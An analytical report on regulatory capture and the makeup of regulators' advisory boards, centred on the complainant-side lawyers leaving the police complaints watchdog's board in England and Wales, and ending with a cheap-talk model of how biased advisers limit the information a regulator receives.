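# Affected parties on regulators' advisory boards, and the risk of capture by the regulated

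## What is a regulator's advisory board for, and who counts as an affected party?

An advisory board is a standing group of outsiders who give an organisation their views but cannot make its decisions. Regulators set up such boards, as do complaints bodies, which look into grievances against police officers, doctors and other professionals. These boards are very common. *Deliberate Participation* (Moffitt, 2014) reports that federal committees in the United States offered more than 70,000 people at least an advisory seat in 2010.

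A lawsuit over credit card late fees shows the three parties that matter to such a board: the regulator, the company it regulates and the people affected by that company's conduct. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over the late fees on her card, which she said broke California law. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes what followed. During the lawsuit the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. Under federal law, that meant Citibank's late fees had to comply only with the law of the state where its card business was based. Citibank had chosen South Dakota because the rules there suited it. When the case reached the Supreme Court, twenty-five states and several consumer organisations backed Smiley. Fifteen states, the bankers' trade association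 and the regulator backed Citibank, and the Court deferred to the regulator.

The Comptroller's office is the regulator here. Citibank is the overseen party, meaning the person, profession or firm whose conduct a regulator or complaints body supervises. Smiley is an affected party, meaning anyone who bears the consequences of the overseen party's conduct, whether or not they have complained. Most people who pay a late fee never sue, but they are still affected parties. A board member who speaks for people like Smiley is a complainant-side member.

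Affected parties do not all want the same thing. Kwak presents the bank's best argument for late fees, which is that if it cannot charge late payers for the risk they create, it will raise the interest rate for everybody, so a cardholder who always pays on time may be better off with the fee. Some affected parties are easy to overlook. Arras and Beyers (2019), in *Access to European Union Agencies*, mention small firms, which may struggle to raise risk capital when a regulator tightens the rules on lending. Reserving a seat for "the consumer" or "the public" does not specify which of these groups it represents.

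### What a board can do, and who sits on it

The committees that Arras and Beyers studied at European Union regulatory agencies are typical advisory boards. They are permanent, and a limited number of interest groups, companies and independent experts hold seats for long periods. A regulation sometimes specifies the kinds of members required, but the agency generally has some discretion over whom it picks. In a public consultation, by contrast, anyone may respond. Committee members often comment on drafts before the public sees them, and they meet officials face to face, so a seat is valuable even though it carries no power to decide.

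A regulator can read an advisory board's opinion and still do what it had planned, whereas a board with decision power can itself approve, delay or forbid something, or appoint those who can. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into American air travel, had decision power. The economist George Stigler observed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that the board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

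A representative member speaks for a named group, such as a trade association, a union or a patients' organisation. The people who appoint an independent member choose them for their own judgement or expertise and expect them to have no stake in the outcome. Moffitt quotes the chairman of a US Food and Drug Administration committee on allergy drugs, who told his members in 1993 to listen carefully to the companies and to the agency and to be neither advocates nor adversaries of either. That describes an independent member's job well, but a representative is there to be an advocate, so a trade association's delegate is not at fault for arguing the trade's case. Problems arise when nobody on the board has the job of arguing the opposing case, or when a member with a stake sits as an independent.

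### Why regulators want outside advice

The most obvious reason for a regulator to have an advisory board is to get information. An official at one EU agency told Arras and Beyers that 140 staff could not possibly know what was happening in every country the agency covered. The firms that a rule targets learn the relevant facts in the course of business.

Regulators also want early warning of objections. Another official said the agency hoped to avoid writing a rule and then having to change it because nobody could comply. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains that a US agency that leaves out the best-informed companies at the drafting stage can expect them to challenge the finished rule in court with technical evidence the agency lacks. Training materials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) encourage staff to consult early because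 it brings in outside information, builds support and saves effort.

The remaining reason is legitimacy. An unelected agency depends on a reputation for impartiality, which it can protect by showing that it consulted widely. As an example of what happens when that reputation weakens, Arras and Beyers cite the European Food Safety Authority's 2015 conclusion that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. Environmental groups objected, with the World Health Organization's cancer agency on their side, and the dispute soon shifted from toxicology to how close the Authority was to the industry.

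A regulator that lacks information will tend to fill its advisory board with people from the organisations it regulates, since they have most of the technical knowledge. If it is more worried about legitimacy, it has reason to distribute the seats more widely. Much of the variation between boards probably depends on which concern is stronger when members are chosen, though a regulator that wants to know how a rule affects customers or neighbours also has reason to invite them for their information.

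### Regulatory capture

When a regulator listens mostly to the party it oversees, the standard fear is regulatory capture. The idea owes a great deal to Stigler's article, although the phrase does not occur in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works primarily for its benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political power seldom asks for cash, because newcomers would enter the industry to share it. It prefers control over who may enter the trade, curbs on rival products, or fixed prices. One of his examples comes from the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to lorries. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

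Engstrom (2013) summarises the classic account, in which small groups often win contests over regulation because costs and benefits fall unevenly and some groups find it much harder than others to organise. A rule on late fees may be worth millions to a bank but only a few dollars to each cardholder, so the bank hires lawyers while cardholders do little more than complain.

Stigler's "as a rule" goes too far. A fiftieth-anniversary reassessment in the online magazine ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain more broadly that scholars and journalists see capture wherever an industry does well, and they propose a stricter definition. In their sense, capture is the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away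 from the public interest and towards its own interests. Anyone who alleges it should supply

- an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn,
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that the industry gained or that it had a motive is not enough for them. The public interest is the hardest item to define. Carpenter suggests in a ProMarket article that one can look for it in statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld.

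Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still gains something from the regulation, while under strong capture it would do better with no regulation or a wholly new regime. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which the regulated party gets rules or enforcement weakened. A police complaints body doesn't control entry to a market, so if police influence distorted its work, the likely sign would be fewer or weaker investigations. Carpenter and Moss write mostly about industries, but they accept that other regulated actors, including labour unions, can distort regulation in the same way.

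### How influence reaches the regulator

Material reward is the oldest explanation of regulatory capture. Kwak lists its usual forms: bribes, the prospect of a better-paid job in the industry, an agency budget that depends on the firms it supervises, and legislators who accept a firm's support and then pressure the agency. He writes that before the financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision seemed to court fee-paying banks by promising lax regulation.

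A regulator can also be influenced by a party it oversees because it depends on that party's information. Wagner calls an extreme form of this "information capture", the use of excessive and costly information to gain control over a regulator's decisions. American agencies must consider every submission they receive, and well-funded companies can send a great many. Each one makes the file more technical and more expensive for everyone else to follow, so groups with little money drop out. Wagner cites a preliminary study of EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants in which industry supplied more than 76 per cent of the comments and took part in every rulemaking. Public interest representatives, who here included state and local regulators, supplied about 5 per cent and took part in fewer than half. Even officials who distrust the industry end up working closely with it, because they need its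 knowledge to write a rule that will survive in court. Wagner thinks citizen and science advisory panels could be part of the remedy, because they widen the range of information and views an agency hears. A panel made up of the same companies would presumably make the dependence worse.

Shared outlook and social ties can also lead to what Kwak calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, and people they know socially. He describes a visit by staff of the new US consumer finance bureau to a large bank in 2010. An employee of the bank's regulator, who was also present, told a bank executive "No, I'm one of you" after being mistaken for a bureau employee.

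The evidence for this last mechanism is indirect. Kwak relies on experiments in which, for instance, people gave more money to members of their own group even when the groups were arbitrary, and on a study of Swiss officer trainees who trusted their own platoon more than others. None of these people were acting as regulators. Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, and that it is not necessarily capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense. Carpenter and Moss agree, and ask for the same proof of harm and deliberate effort as in any other case.

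Wagner's account fits Carpenter and Moss's definition even less well, because she holds that information capture can happen when the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anybody. The difference is partly one of wording, but it affects what counts as evidence. In this report, "regulatory capture" means that regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards the regulated party's interest by that party's own action or influence. "Influence" can include the mechanisms Wagner and Kwak describe. A claim that the regulated party acted on purpose needs the further proof that Carpenter and Moss demand.

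### Independent of whom?

People who call a regulator independent often mean that ministers and legislators cannot tell it what to do, but they may also mean that it keeps its distance from those it oversees. Arras and Beyers note that the case for handing decisions to expert agencies rests on both kinds of independence, and a body can have one without the other. A regulator that no minister can instruct may still get its income, its recruits and most of its facts from the party it oversees. Carpenter and Moss go further and suggest that enforcement often weakens inside an agency precisely because it has become more independent of the legislature. Conversely, a government department can take daily orders from a minister and have no ties to the firms it inspects.

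The government and the overseen party are harder to separate in policing, because the police are part of the state. Giving an interior ministry a seat on a police complaints board gives one to both the government and the department responsible for policing. When a complaints body advertises its independence from government, complainants would therefore still want to know whether it is independent of the police.

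### External feedback, and what a lopsided board proves

An advisory board's usefulness as a check on the regulator depends on more than its independence. This report's working definition of external feedback is criticism that gives the regulator information it lacked, comes from people free to give it, and receives an answer. Other writers may define the term differently.

If the Comptroller's office had kept an advisory board on card fees, a member from a debt advice charity who described how fees pile up on people already behind would probably have told bank supervisors something new. That member might have withheld the criticism, or made it very mild, if the charity depended on the regulator for its grant or if the regulator could drop the member at will. And if the regulator had filed the board's minutes without responding, it would have received information without giving any feedback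 process a chance to work. When an EU agency closes a public consultation, it publishes a report that summarises the submissions and explains how far they changed the proposal. A reasoned refusal in such a report would count as a response.

Many boards are weighted towards those being overseen. Moffitt cites an estimate that about 38 per cent of the members of US federal advisory committees in 1985 came from private industry. The imbalance can be much greater. In 2008, auditors found that only two of the fifteen member organisations on the police complaints board of England and Wales came from outside government, police and staff interests. A membership list does not establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standards, since it shows neither a shift in policy nor anybody's intent. An imbalance can also arise innocently, because the regulator needed technical knowledge or the other side lacked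 the money or the wish to attend. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, separates clear cases, where an agency under heavy industry influence abjectly fails to protect the public, from those where it merely adopts a policy that the regulated happen to favour.

Arras and Beyers compared the members of EU agency committees with the organisations that answered the agencies' open consultations. Regulated businesses held a strong position on the committees but had no systematic advantage in gaining seats, and non-business groups were somewhat better represented there than in the consultations. These findings are only partly reassuring. Open consultations already favour those who have the resources to respond, so a committee that is no more skewed may still be far from balanced, and a count of seats does not show whose advice the agencies took.

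Lopsidedness is still a reason to worry, because it makes each kind of influence easier. The regulator gets most of its facts from the regulated party, through people it comes to know and perhaps to resemble, some of whom may be future employers. Doole, Stephens and Bertram propose treating capture as a risk present throughout a regulatory system, which suits decisions about membership better than a yes-or-no finding of capture. Carpenter and Moss admit that their own standard for identifying capture may miss some real cases. A high standard makes sense for accusing a regulator of having been captured, but people choosing next year's board members can act on much weaker evidence.

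## What happened when complainants' lawyers left the police watchdog's advisory board?

The Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC) oversaw complaints against the police in England and Wales from April 2004 until 2018. Its advisory board had fifteen members, two of which were complainant-side organisations. Parliament created the IPCC because the public had little confidence in its predecessor, the Police Complaints Authority. The old authority could supervise police investigations of complaints but could not investigate complaints itself, according to *Appellants’, Complainants’ and Police Officers’ Satisfaction with the Independent Police Complaints Commission* (May, Warburton and Hearnden, 2008). The IPCC had its own investigators for the most serious cases.

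The fullest account of the board is in the National Audit Office's *The Independent Police Complaints Commission* (2008). The Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, examined the IPCC after its first four years. By then the IPCC had just under 400 staff and twelve commissioners, whom the Home Secretary appointed. People made nearly 29,000 complaints against the police in 2007–08, and local forces dealt with most of them alone. The IPCC opened 100 investigations with its own staff, directed 152 that local officers carried out, and supervised another 245. It also received 4,141 appeals, mostly from people challenging how a force had handled their complaint. It could recommend that a force discipline an officer, or send a file to prosecutors, but it could not punish or prosecute anyone.

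### The board and its members

The advisory board met every quarter from 2004. Under its terms of reference, it was to

- establish and maintain working relationships between the IPCC and the main national stakeholders,
- have "challenging conversations" about the IPCC's priorities,
- use its members' experience to make the new complaints system more effective,
- absorb the perspectives of its members' organisations, and
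- help develop policies for the system and for the IPCC's role in it.

These terms did not oblige the IPCC to answer the board's criticisms or give the board a right to review individual cases. Even so, the auditors described the board as the main forum in which outside groups could tell commissioners and senior managers how the IPCC was performing.

The table below groups the fifteen members on the auditors' list by their relation to the people whose conduct the IPCC examined.

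| Member | What it was or whom it spoke for | Relation to the IPCC's work |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | London's main police force | Overseen party |
| Association of Chief Police Officers | Chief officers | Overseen party |
| Superintendents' Association | Superintendents | Overseen party |
| Police Federation | Officers below superintendent | Overseen party |
| National Black Police Association | Black officers and staff | Overseen party |
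| Unison | Police staff who are not officers | Overseen party |
| HM Revenue & Customs | Tax and customs authority | Overseen party |
| PCS HMRC Group | Revenue and customs staff | Overseen party |
| Home Office | Ministry responsible for policing | Other public body |
| Crown Prosecution Service | Public prosecutors | Other public body |
| HM Inspectorate of Constabulary | Inspectors of police forces | Other public body |
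| Association of Police Authorities | Local bodies that supervised forces | Other public body |
| INQUEST | Families bereaved by deaths involving the police | Complainant side |
| Citizens Advice Bureaux | Members of the public seeking advice | Complainant side |
| IPCC | The complaints body itself | Host |

The auditors correctly counted two members from outside government, police and staff interests, but this does not mean that the other thirteen all shared the interests of the police. The thirteen included the IPCC itself, prosecutors, who use the IPCC's evidence to decide whether to charge officers, inspectors, who report on the failings of police forces, and police authorities, which had to check that forces carried out the IPCC's recommendations. On a strict count, eight of the fifteen members represented organisations or staff whose conduct the IPCC examined, which is a narrow majority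 but four times the number on the complainants' side.

The Home Office was responsible for policing and supplied over 90 per cent of the IPCC's money. It was also, to some extent, overseen by the IPCC, which had begun to investigate serious allegations against officers of the UK Border Agency, then part of the Home Office. Prosecutors were less closely tied to those the IPCC oversaw, but they rely on the police for evidence in their everyday cases. The auditors do not report how the Home Office or the prosecutors behaved on the board.

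The eight overseen members also disagreed among themselves. Some of the police interviewees in May and colleagues' study feared that an IPCC investigation would make them scapegoats for their organisation's shortcomings. A chief constable might well prefer a finding against one officer to a finding against the force, and the Police Federation would want the opposite. A board that included both could therefore hear them argue over who was to blame. But a complainant may have an interest in findings against both the officer and the force, and only INQUEST and Citizens Advice were there to press for both.

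The imbalance had grown over time. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth*, a set of government replies to parliamentary reports, gives the IPCC's explanation. More statutory and police members had joined as the IPCC began overseeing customs and immigration officers, while personnel changes and a resignation had reduced the non-statutory membership. By 2008 the customs authority and its staff union each had a seat, but no member specifically represented people whom customs officers search or question.

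The Police Action Lawyers' Group, whose members act for people with claims against the police, had already resigned when the auditors made their list, so it does not appear there. The well-known figure of two seats out of fifteen for the complainants' side therefore describes the board after the group left. If nothing else changed, that side had previously held three seats out of sixteen, so its share fell from about 19 per cent to 13 per cent.

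The board probably lost more in expertise than in numbers. After the lawyers left, no member specialised in complaints from people who had survived their encounter with the police. INQUEST specialised in deaths, and Citizens Advice helped with problems of every kind.

### Why the lawyers left

Many of the lawyers had feared from the start that they would be little more than window dressing on the board. Their two representatives, Tony Murphy and Raju Bhatt, said so in a letter quoted in *A watchdog without teeth?* (2008) by the Legal Action Group (LAG), which publishes a magazine for lawyers. Murphy and Bhatt took part anyway because they thought the board could help the IPCC take account of complainants' interests and could provide "an important element of accountability".

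In 2006 Grania Langdon-Down reported in the Law Society Gazette that the group had 140 members and had recently sent the IPCC a dossier of serious concerns about some investigations. Sarah Ricca, the group's convener, would say only that the IPCC had been more robust than its predecessor in some cases. Murphy complained that the police still investigated the vast majority of complaints with little or no meaningful input from the IPCC. Another solicitor, Andre Clovis, objected that the IPCC passed on what lawyers told it but would not disclose its communications with the police. The IPCC's deputy chairman, John Wadham, accepted that there was more to do and hoped lawyers could see that the IPCC wanted to "listen and learn".

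Sources differ on when the group left. The National Audit Office says the group withdrew in November 2007. LAG dated the letter from Murphy and Bhatt to January 2008 and reported their resignation as news a few weeks later. The group may have decided to leave in November and explained its decision in January, but neither source confirms this.

The accounts also emphasise different reasons. The auditors first recorded that the group considered direct talks with the IPCC more productive than board meetings. In a much harsher letter, Murphy and Bhatt wrote that after almost four years their involvement had "reaped little benefit" for complainants and had even done some harm. Catherine Baksi, also in the Gazette, described the withdrawal as a vote of no confidence. She reported that the group accused the IPCC of lacking impartiality and of leaving too much work to inexperienced, poorly trained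 junior staff.

These reasons are compatible, since a group that has stopped expecting anything from a meeting will naturally prefer to talk elsewhere, and the auditors went on to report the stronger complaints. The group had told the IPCC that its representatives were clearly outsiders on the board. It had told the auditors that caseworkers lacked skill and training, and that commissioners and senior staff were difficult to hold accountable for decisions. It still supported the direction of the 2002 legislation and credited it with making the system more transparent, so it had not turned against independent oversight of the police.

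The IPCC's chair, Nick Hardwick, denied that there was a crisis of confidence. He told LAG that the IPCC dealt with the group's members every day without any problems, sometimes agreeing and sometimes not, and he told Baksi that he did not accept the criticism of his caseworkers and investigators. His point about daily contact was reasonable, since the lawyers themselves wanted direct contact. But a solicitor arguing over one client's file can at best get that file corrected, and staff training and the IPCC's priorities were matters for the board.

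The lawyers seem to have been well placed to give external feedback, because they saw cases from the complainant's side and did not rely on the IPCC for their fees, which came almost entirely from legal aid. But they felt they did not get a useful response. Helen Shaw of INQUEST similarly told LAG that until very recently the IPCC had only "paid lip-service" to what her organisation told it about bereaved families. INQUEST had not decided whether to resign as well, and the auditors still listed it as a member later that year.

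The lawyers were not neutral either, since they represented people with claims against the police, and a finding against an officer could presumably help a client's case. The chairman of the Police Federation, Jan Berry, told Langdon-Down that officers tended to see the IPCC as the complainants' spokesperson. Both sides may have accused the IPCC of bias because its work was poor, and the audit gives some support to that explanation. Criticism from both sides therefore doesn't show that the IPCC had the balance about right.

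### How the board looked to each side

When the National Audit Office asked members about the board, the police organisations were generally content with it and found it a useful sounding board. INQUEST, Citizens Advice and the lawyers questioned its usefulness. They doubted they could contribute much to a group with such diverse interests and more than twenty people attending. Since the board had fifteen member organisations, some must have sent more than one person, so the imbalance in the room may have been larger or smaller than the membership list suggests.

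The Superintendents' Association gave the auditors an example of the board working well. In 2007 and 2008 the IPCC reviewed the whole complaints system, in what it called a stock-take, and published ten proposals for consultation in *Building on experience* (2008). The document describes the board as central to the process, from identifying the broad changes needed to working out the proposals. So the board did help make policy, and the lawyers left while that work was under way.

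It is difficult to find a pro-police slant in the stock-take, which criticised the system for treating complainants like witnesses and for being complex, slow and opaque. It also cited the British Crime Survey of 2006–07, in which 64 per cent of people who had complained about the police were very dissatisfied with how the police had handled their complaint. Many officers would have welcomed its criticism that the system concentrated too much on blame and too little on resolving complaints quickly. Complainants might have welcomed it too, since most respondents to the IPCC's own survey wanted an explanation or an apology for less serious matters and few wanted punishment. The document doesn't show which ideas came from the board. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this episode does not prove capture, because it doesn't show that policy moved away from the public interest or that the police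 members pushed it there.

### Were the lawyers right about the casework?

The auditors examined the IPCC's training and procedures, and several of their findings on these matched the lawyers' criticisms. They did not judge whether the IPCC had decided any individual case correctly, so their work cannot settle the charge of bias.

Investigators had a six-week accredited course, but comparable training for casework staff began only in April 2008, after the lawyers had left, and the IPCC did not expect all its caseworkers to finish it before March 2010. When the IPCC lost or conceded legal challenges, it was usually because casework managers had made mistakes in handling appeals or closing cases, or because of a decision not to disclose evidence. In 25 per cent of the relevant cases they sampled, the auditors found no auditable record that a commissioner had signed off the investigation report,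 although the IPCC's own procedures required it.

Some police officers had a similar complaint about skills. Of the 30 officers and police staff whom May and colleagues interviewed, 16 thought IPCC investigators were inexperienced and lacked the skills for complex investigations. This only partly overlaps with the complaint from the lawyers, who had mostly criticised junior caseworkers. Staff in police forces' own professional standards departments praised the quality of the IPCC's work and complained mainly about delays.

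Hardwick was therefore too quick to reject the lawyers' criticism of caseworkers, at least on training, where auditors confirmed the problem within the year. The National Audit Office does not report what the minutes of board meetings contain, so it is unclear whether anyone discussed the problem there.

### Independent on paper

The IPCC nevertheless did well on formal independence. The auditors judged its relations with the government and the police against eight criteria that an international organisation of state auditors uses to assess its members' independence. Its powers rested on a statute, and the government could not remove a commissioner during a fixed term except for gross misconduct. The IPCC could look into any complaint or referral, obtain information from the police, and decide when and how to publish its reports. Its weakest points were its dependence on Home Office money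 and its patchy records of whether forces had accepted its recommendations.

None of the eight criteria covers where an organisation gets its advice. A complaints body could meet all of them with no complainant on its advisory board, or with no advisory board at all. So the IPCC could get good marks even though its board was lopsided.

The board mattered more because few other outsiders looked at the IPCC's work. The IPCC had no regular arrangement for external review of its investigations or casework, though it had sometimes hired the Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland to review cases. It told the auditors that impartial experts were hard to find. It relied instead on its commissioners and on internal checks, and the checks were failing. Investigators were supposed to complete a 33-page self-assessment for each independent investigation, which one investigator said could take a day and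 a half. The review team received 55 forms in a year when the IPCC started 100 investigations, and a senior investigator reviewed only 19 of those cases.

Complainants could also go to court, and by the end of March 2008 they had given notice of 151 possible challenges. In 78 of these, the complainant took the matter no further or the court refused permission. The IPCC reached a compromise in 10, gave way wholly or partly in nine, and won three at a hearing. The rest were still pending or had no recorded outcome. The IPCC had never lost a case over the substance of an investigation report, but its policy was to contest only cases it expected to win, so its court record is only modest evidence of good work. A court ruling on one decision is also a poor substitute for general advice on how the IPCC treated people.

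### The missing complainants

Even if complainants had little voice on the board, the IPCC could have asked them directly for their views. Its survey of the general public in late 2007 found that 88 per cent of those who had heard of the IPCC thought it would treat them fairly if they complained. But it had not asked complainants, appellants or the officers under investigation how it had handled their own cases, something the Northern Irish ombudsman did routinely.

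The National Audit Office tried to fill the gap by commissioning May and colleagues at King's College London to interview 30 complainants and 30 police officers from the IPCC's independent investigations, and 100 people who had appealed. They reached their targets for officers and appellants, but only six complainants agreed to take part. The auditors decided that six interviews were too few to support any conclusions and left the whole survey out of the main report, but published it separately.

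The researchers' account of their sample suggests that they interviewed fewer complainants than police officers mainly because they had fewer complainants to approach. Exclusions had left only 27, of whom six (22 per cent) took part. The researchers approached 93 officers, and three more came forward through their Police Federation representatives. If those three are among the 30 police interviewees, 29 per cent of the officers approached took part, so complainants were only modestly less willing to talk.

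Bereaved families made up a large part of those exclusions. At one stage, the researchers removed 34 of the sample's 103 allegations because they involved a bereaved relative. The auditors' report says this was done out of tact and sensitivity, on the IPCC's advice, while May and colleagues cite lack of time. The survey therefore missed the families INQUEST spoke for on the board.

The interviews also show that the police were much better organised than complainants. The Police Federation helped to publicise the research among officers. Twenty-eight of the 30 police interviewees had union representation throughout the investigation, while two of the six complainants had sought advice from a solicitor. This is the uneven capacity to organise that Engstrom describes, and here the stakes may be just as high for a complainant as for an officer. The IPCC pointed out that no single umbrella group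 represented complainants, which made it harder to fill seats on their side.

Many people appealed to the IPCC. Just over half had been confident at the outset that it would treat their appeal fairly, but 80 per cent were dissatisfied with how it had dealt with the appeal. Some of that dissatisfaction is surely disappointment at losing, since the IPCC rejected 76 per cent of the appeals it decided in 2006–07. Still, a board can pass on this sort of information only if some of its members meet appellants.

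### The IPCC closes the board

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee took up the audit in March 2009. UK Parliament's *Committee reports on Independent Police Complaints Commission* (2009) quotes the committee's chairman, Edward Leigh, as calling the board "heavily weighted" towards government, police and staff. The committee asked the IPCC to reconsider the board's composition and make it more representative of all relevant interest groups.

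The IPCC said it agreed, and then abolished the board. In the Treasury minutes, it said the board had been particularly valuable in the early years, but that the IPCC had matured and now had effective direct contact with most of the members. The lawyers had given a similar reason for leaving, but it had different consequences when the IPCC adopted it, because most of the members were public bodies or police organisations, and they kept their separate access to the IPCC after the shared meeting ended.

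The IPCC planned to replace the board with a "Community Consultation Panel" that would have no members from the police or government. The plans were at an early stage, and the IPCC expected a first meeting in late summer 2009. This would stop police organisations from outnumbering everybody else. But the panel's members were to offer the perspectives of the communities they represented, which need not include experience of bringing a complaint. The two sides would also no longer hear and answer each other, so the IPCC's staff would have to compare what each had told them in private. That seems a real loss, although the lawyers' experience suggests that the old meetings had made little use of the opportunity.

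The parliamentary criticism had clearer effects elsewhere. By early 2009 the IPCC was surveying appellants across England and Wales and had begun to survey complainants and officers from investigations it conducted or managed. It had intended to start its surveys in April 2008 but postponed them to learn from the auditors' exercise. It also signed agreements with the police ombudsmen of Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland allowing the bodies to review one another's investigations. The committee had wanted outsiders to check a sample of cases, but under the agreements a review would follow a request from a chief executive. The organisation under review could therefore have considerable influence over which cases outsiders saw.

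### Later criticism and the limits of the resignation as a cause

The complainants' side went on criticising the IPCC in Parliament. The witnesses at a Home Affairs Committee session on the IPCC in February 2010 included the Justice4Jean campaign, the former IPCC commissioner John Crawley, and Hardwick (UK Parliament, *MPs investigate work of the Independent Police Complaints Commission*, 2010). The committee's April report strongly criticised the IPCC for, among other things, handling cases in a distant and unsympathetic way and having no clear measures of success for its £35 million annual budget (UK Parliament, *Independent Police Complaints Commission fails to inspire trust, say MPs*, 2010). It also acknowledged some tangible, high-profile successes. Hardwick called the report unbalanced in the IPCC's reply (2010), pointing out that the Public Accounts Committee had credited the IPCC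 with improving access to the complaints system and raising public confidence in it.

The IPCC soon lost outside advisers again. After police shot Mark Duggan in London in 2011, it set up a community reference group of three men to help maintain local confidence in its investigation. Two of them resigned, The Justice Gap reported in *IPCC not fit purpose?*. One was Stafford Scott, who had joined despite telling LAG in 2008 that the IPCC had "no credibility". He said its errors had destroyed his faith in the investigation. The group had no police majority to outvote him, so an unbalanced membership cannot explain why he left.

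The lawyers' group was the first witness when the Home Affairs Committee returned to the subject in July 2012. UK Parliament's *Home Affairs Committee publishes report on the IPCC* (2013) lists the committee's findings: appeals had overloaded the IPCC, serious cases of corruption and misconduct were under-investigated, and the IPCC's dependence on former officers and on police forces' resources continued to undermine public trust. Johnstone (2013), in *Police complaints commission needs urgent reform, say MPs*, reported that people had made 8,542 allegations of police corruption between 2008 and 2011, and that only around 837 had reached the IPCC. The committee called the IPCC "woefully under-equipped". The lawyers' group thought money was only part of the problem and blamed poor investigations on a culture of indifference, according to The Justice Gap.

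These failings cannot be attributed to the 2007 resignation. The lawyers had complained about weak investigations in 2006, while still on the board, and the faults in training and sign-off that the auditors found had also developed during their membership. The IPCC's workload had also risen, from 31 independent investigations in 2004–05 to 100 in 2007–08. Its powers, its budget and its reliance on former police officers were largely outside any advisory board's control.

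The resignation reduced the complainants' share of the seats, and the IPCC named it as one reason for the imbalance. It probably also drew wider attention to the imbalance, since the auditors interviewed the group and cited its resignation letter. It may have contributed to the board's closure, but the IPCC gave other reasons, and by then it was also facing criticism from the auditors and Parliament. There is no comparable board on which the lawyers stayed, so the size of any effect on the IPCC's decisions is unknown.

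The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) replaced the IPCC in 2018. Its critics included four organisations that had once sat on the IPCC's advisory board. The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021) records a session in January 2021 at which INQUEST's director appeared beside a lawyer representing both the Police Action Lawyers' Group and INQUEST's network of lawyers, followed by the Police Federation and the Superintendents' Association. MPs could put one side's criticisms to the other in public, though in an occasional inquiry rather than every three months.

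The IOPC also had a Youth Panel, which addressed a gap the IPCC had identified in its stock-take. People aged 15 to 24 had been less satisfied with their contact with the police, less aware of the IPCC and more hesitant about complaining. Amania Scott-Samuels, a panel member, was a witness when the Home Affairs Committee took evidence again in March 2021. She was also "reverse mentor" to the IOPC's director general, Michael Lockwood, a role in which a younger or more junior person advises a senior one. That gave her a direct route to him, but young people are a much wider group than people who have complained about the police.

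In its 2022 report, the committee called on the government to urgently appoint an independent chair alongside the director general. It also praised the IOPC's "significant strides" since 2018, as the UK Government noted in its response. An independent chair could give the director general someone to answer to within the organisation, but complainants would still need their own way to tell the IOPC how it had treated them.

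## Why might advisers with the same interests tell a regulator less?

The police organisations on the IPCC's advisory board knew more than the IPCC about how police forces worked, and they had a stake in what it decided. Since the early 1980s, economists have used simple mathematical models to work out how much a sensible decision-maker can learn from such advisers. The models leave out friendship, careers and shared outlook, so any loss of information in them comes from differing interests alone.

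### One adviser whom nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, describe an adviser who knows a fact that a decision-maker does not. The adviser sends a message, and the decision-maker then makes a choice that affects them both. The adviser faces no direct penalty for any message, and the decision-maker cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk. The adviser's bias, written *b*, is the gap between the decision the adviser wants and the one the decision-maker would make if it knew the same facts. Bias in this sense is a difference in interests and does not imply bad character.

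Suppose a complaints body has to set a time limit for police forces to answer complaints. As far as it knows, the right limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 days. A police representative knows the right limit but always wants ten days more. For each of them, the harm from an error grows with the square of its size, so one large error is worse than several small ones adding up to the same total.

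If the complaints body believed whatever number it heard, the representative would add ten days. If it subtracted ten days to compensate, the representative would add twenty. The complaints body therefore cannot rely on an exact figure, but it can rely on a vaguer report. Suppose the representative reports only "short" or "long", with the dividing line at 30 days. The complaints body sets the limit at 15 days, the middle of the range from 0 to 30, if it hears "short", and at 65 if it hears "long". A representative who knows that the right limit is exactly 30 days would like 40, and is indifferent between the two messages because 15 and 65 are equally far from 40. If the right limit is lower, the representative prefers 15, and if it is higher, 65, so the representative never gains by lying.

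A dividing line at 50 days would not work. The complaints body would set a limit of 25 days if it heard "short" and 75 days if it heard "long". A representative who knew that the right limit was 45 days would want 55. Since 55 is closer to 75 than to 25, the representative would say "long" even though the truthful answer was "short".

The same reasoning limits the number of distinguishable messages for any bias *b*. If the full range is 1, a bias of ten days is *b* = 0.1. The adviser must be indifferent between the two neighbouring decisions at each dividing line, which makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *N* intervals, these increases add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must be below 1 to leave room for the shortest interval. When *b* = 0.1, the total is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the representative can send at most two distinguishable messages.

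The table shows how the advice becomes coarser as the bias grows. The variance is the average squared error that remains when the adviser and decision-maker use as many messages as they can. Its square root gives a typical error in days.

| Adviser's bias | Distinguishable messages | Remaining variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (1 day) | 7 | 0.003 | 6 days |
| 0.05 (5 days) | 3 | 0.016 | 13 days |
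| 0.1 (10 days) | 2 | 0.031 | 18 days |
| 0.2 (20 days) | 2 | 0.061 | 25 days |
| 0.3 (30 days) | 1 | 0.083 | 29 days |

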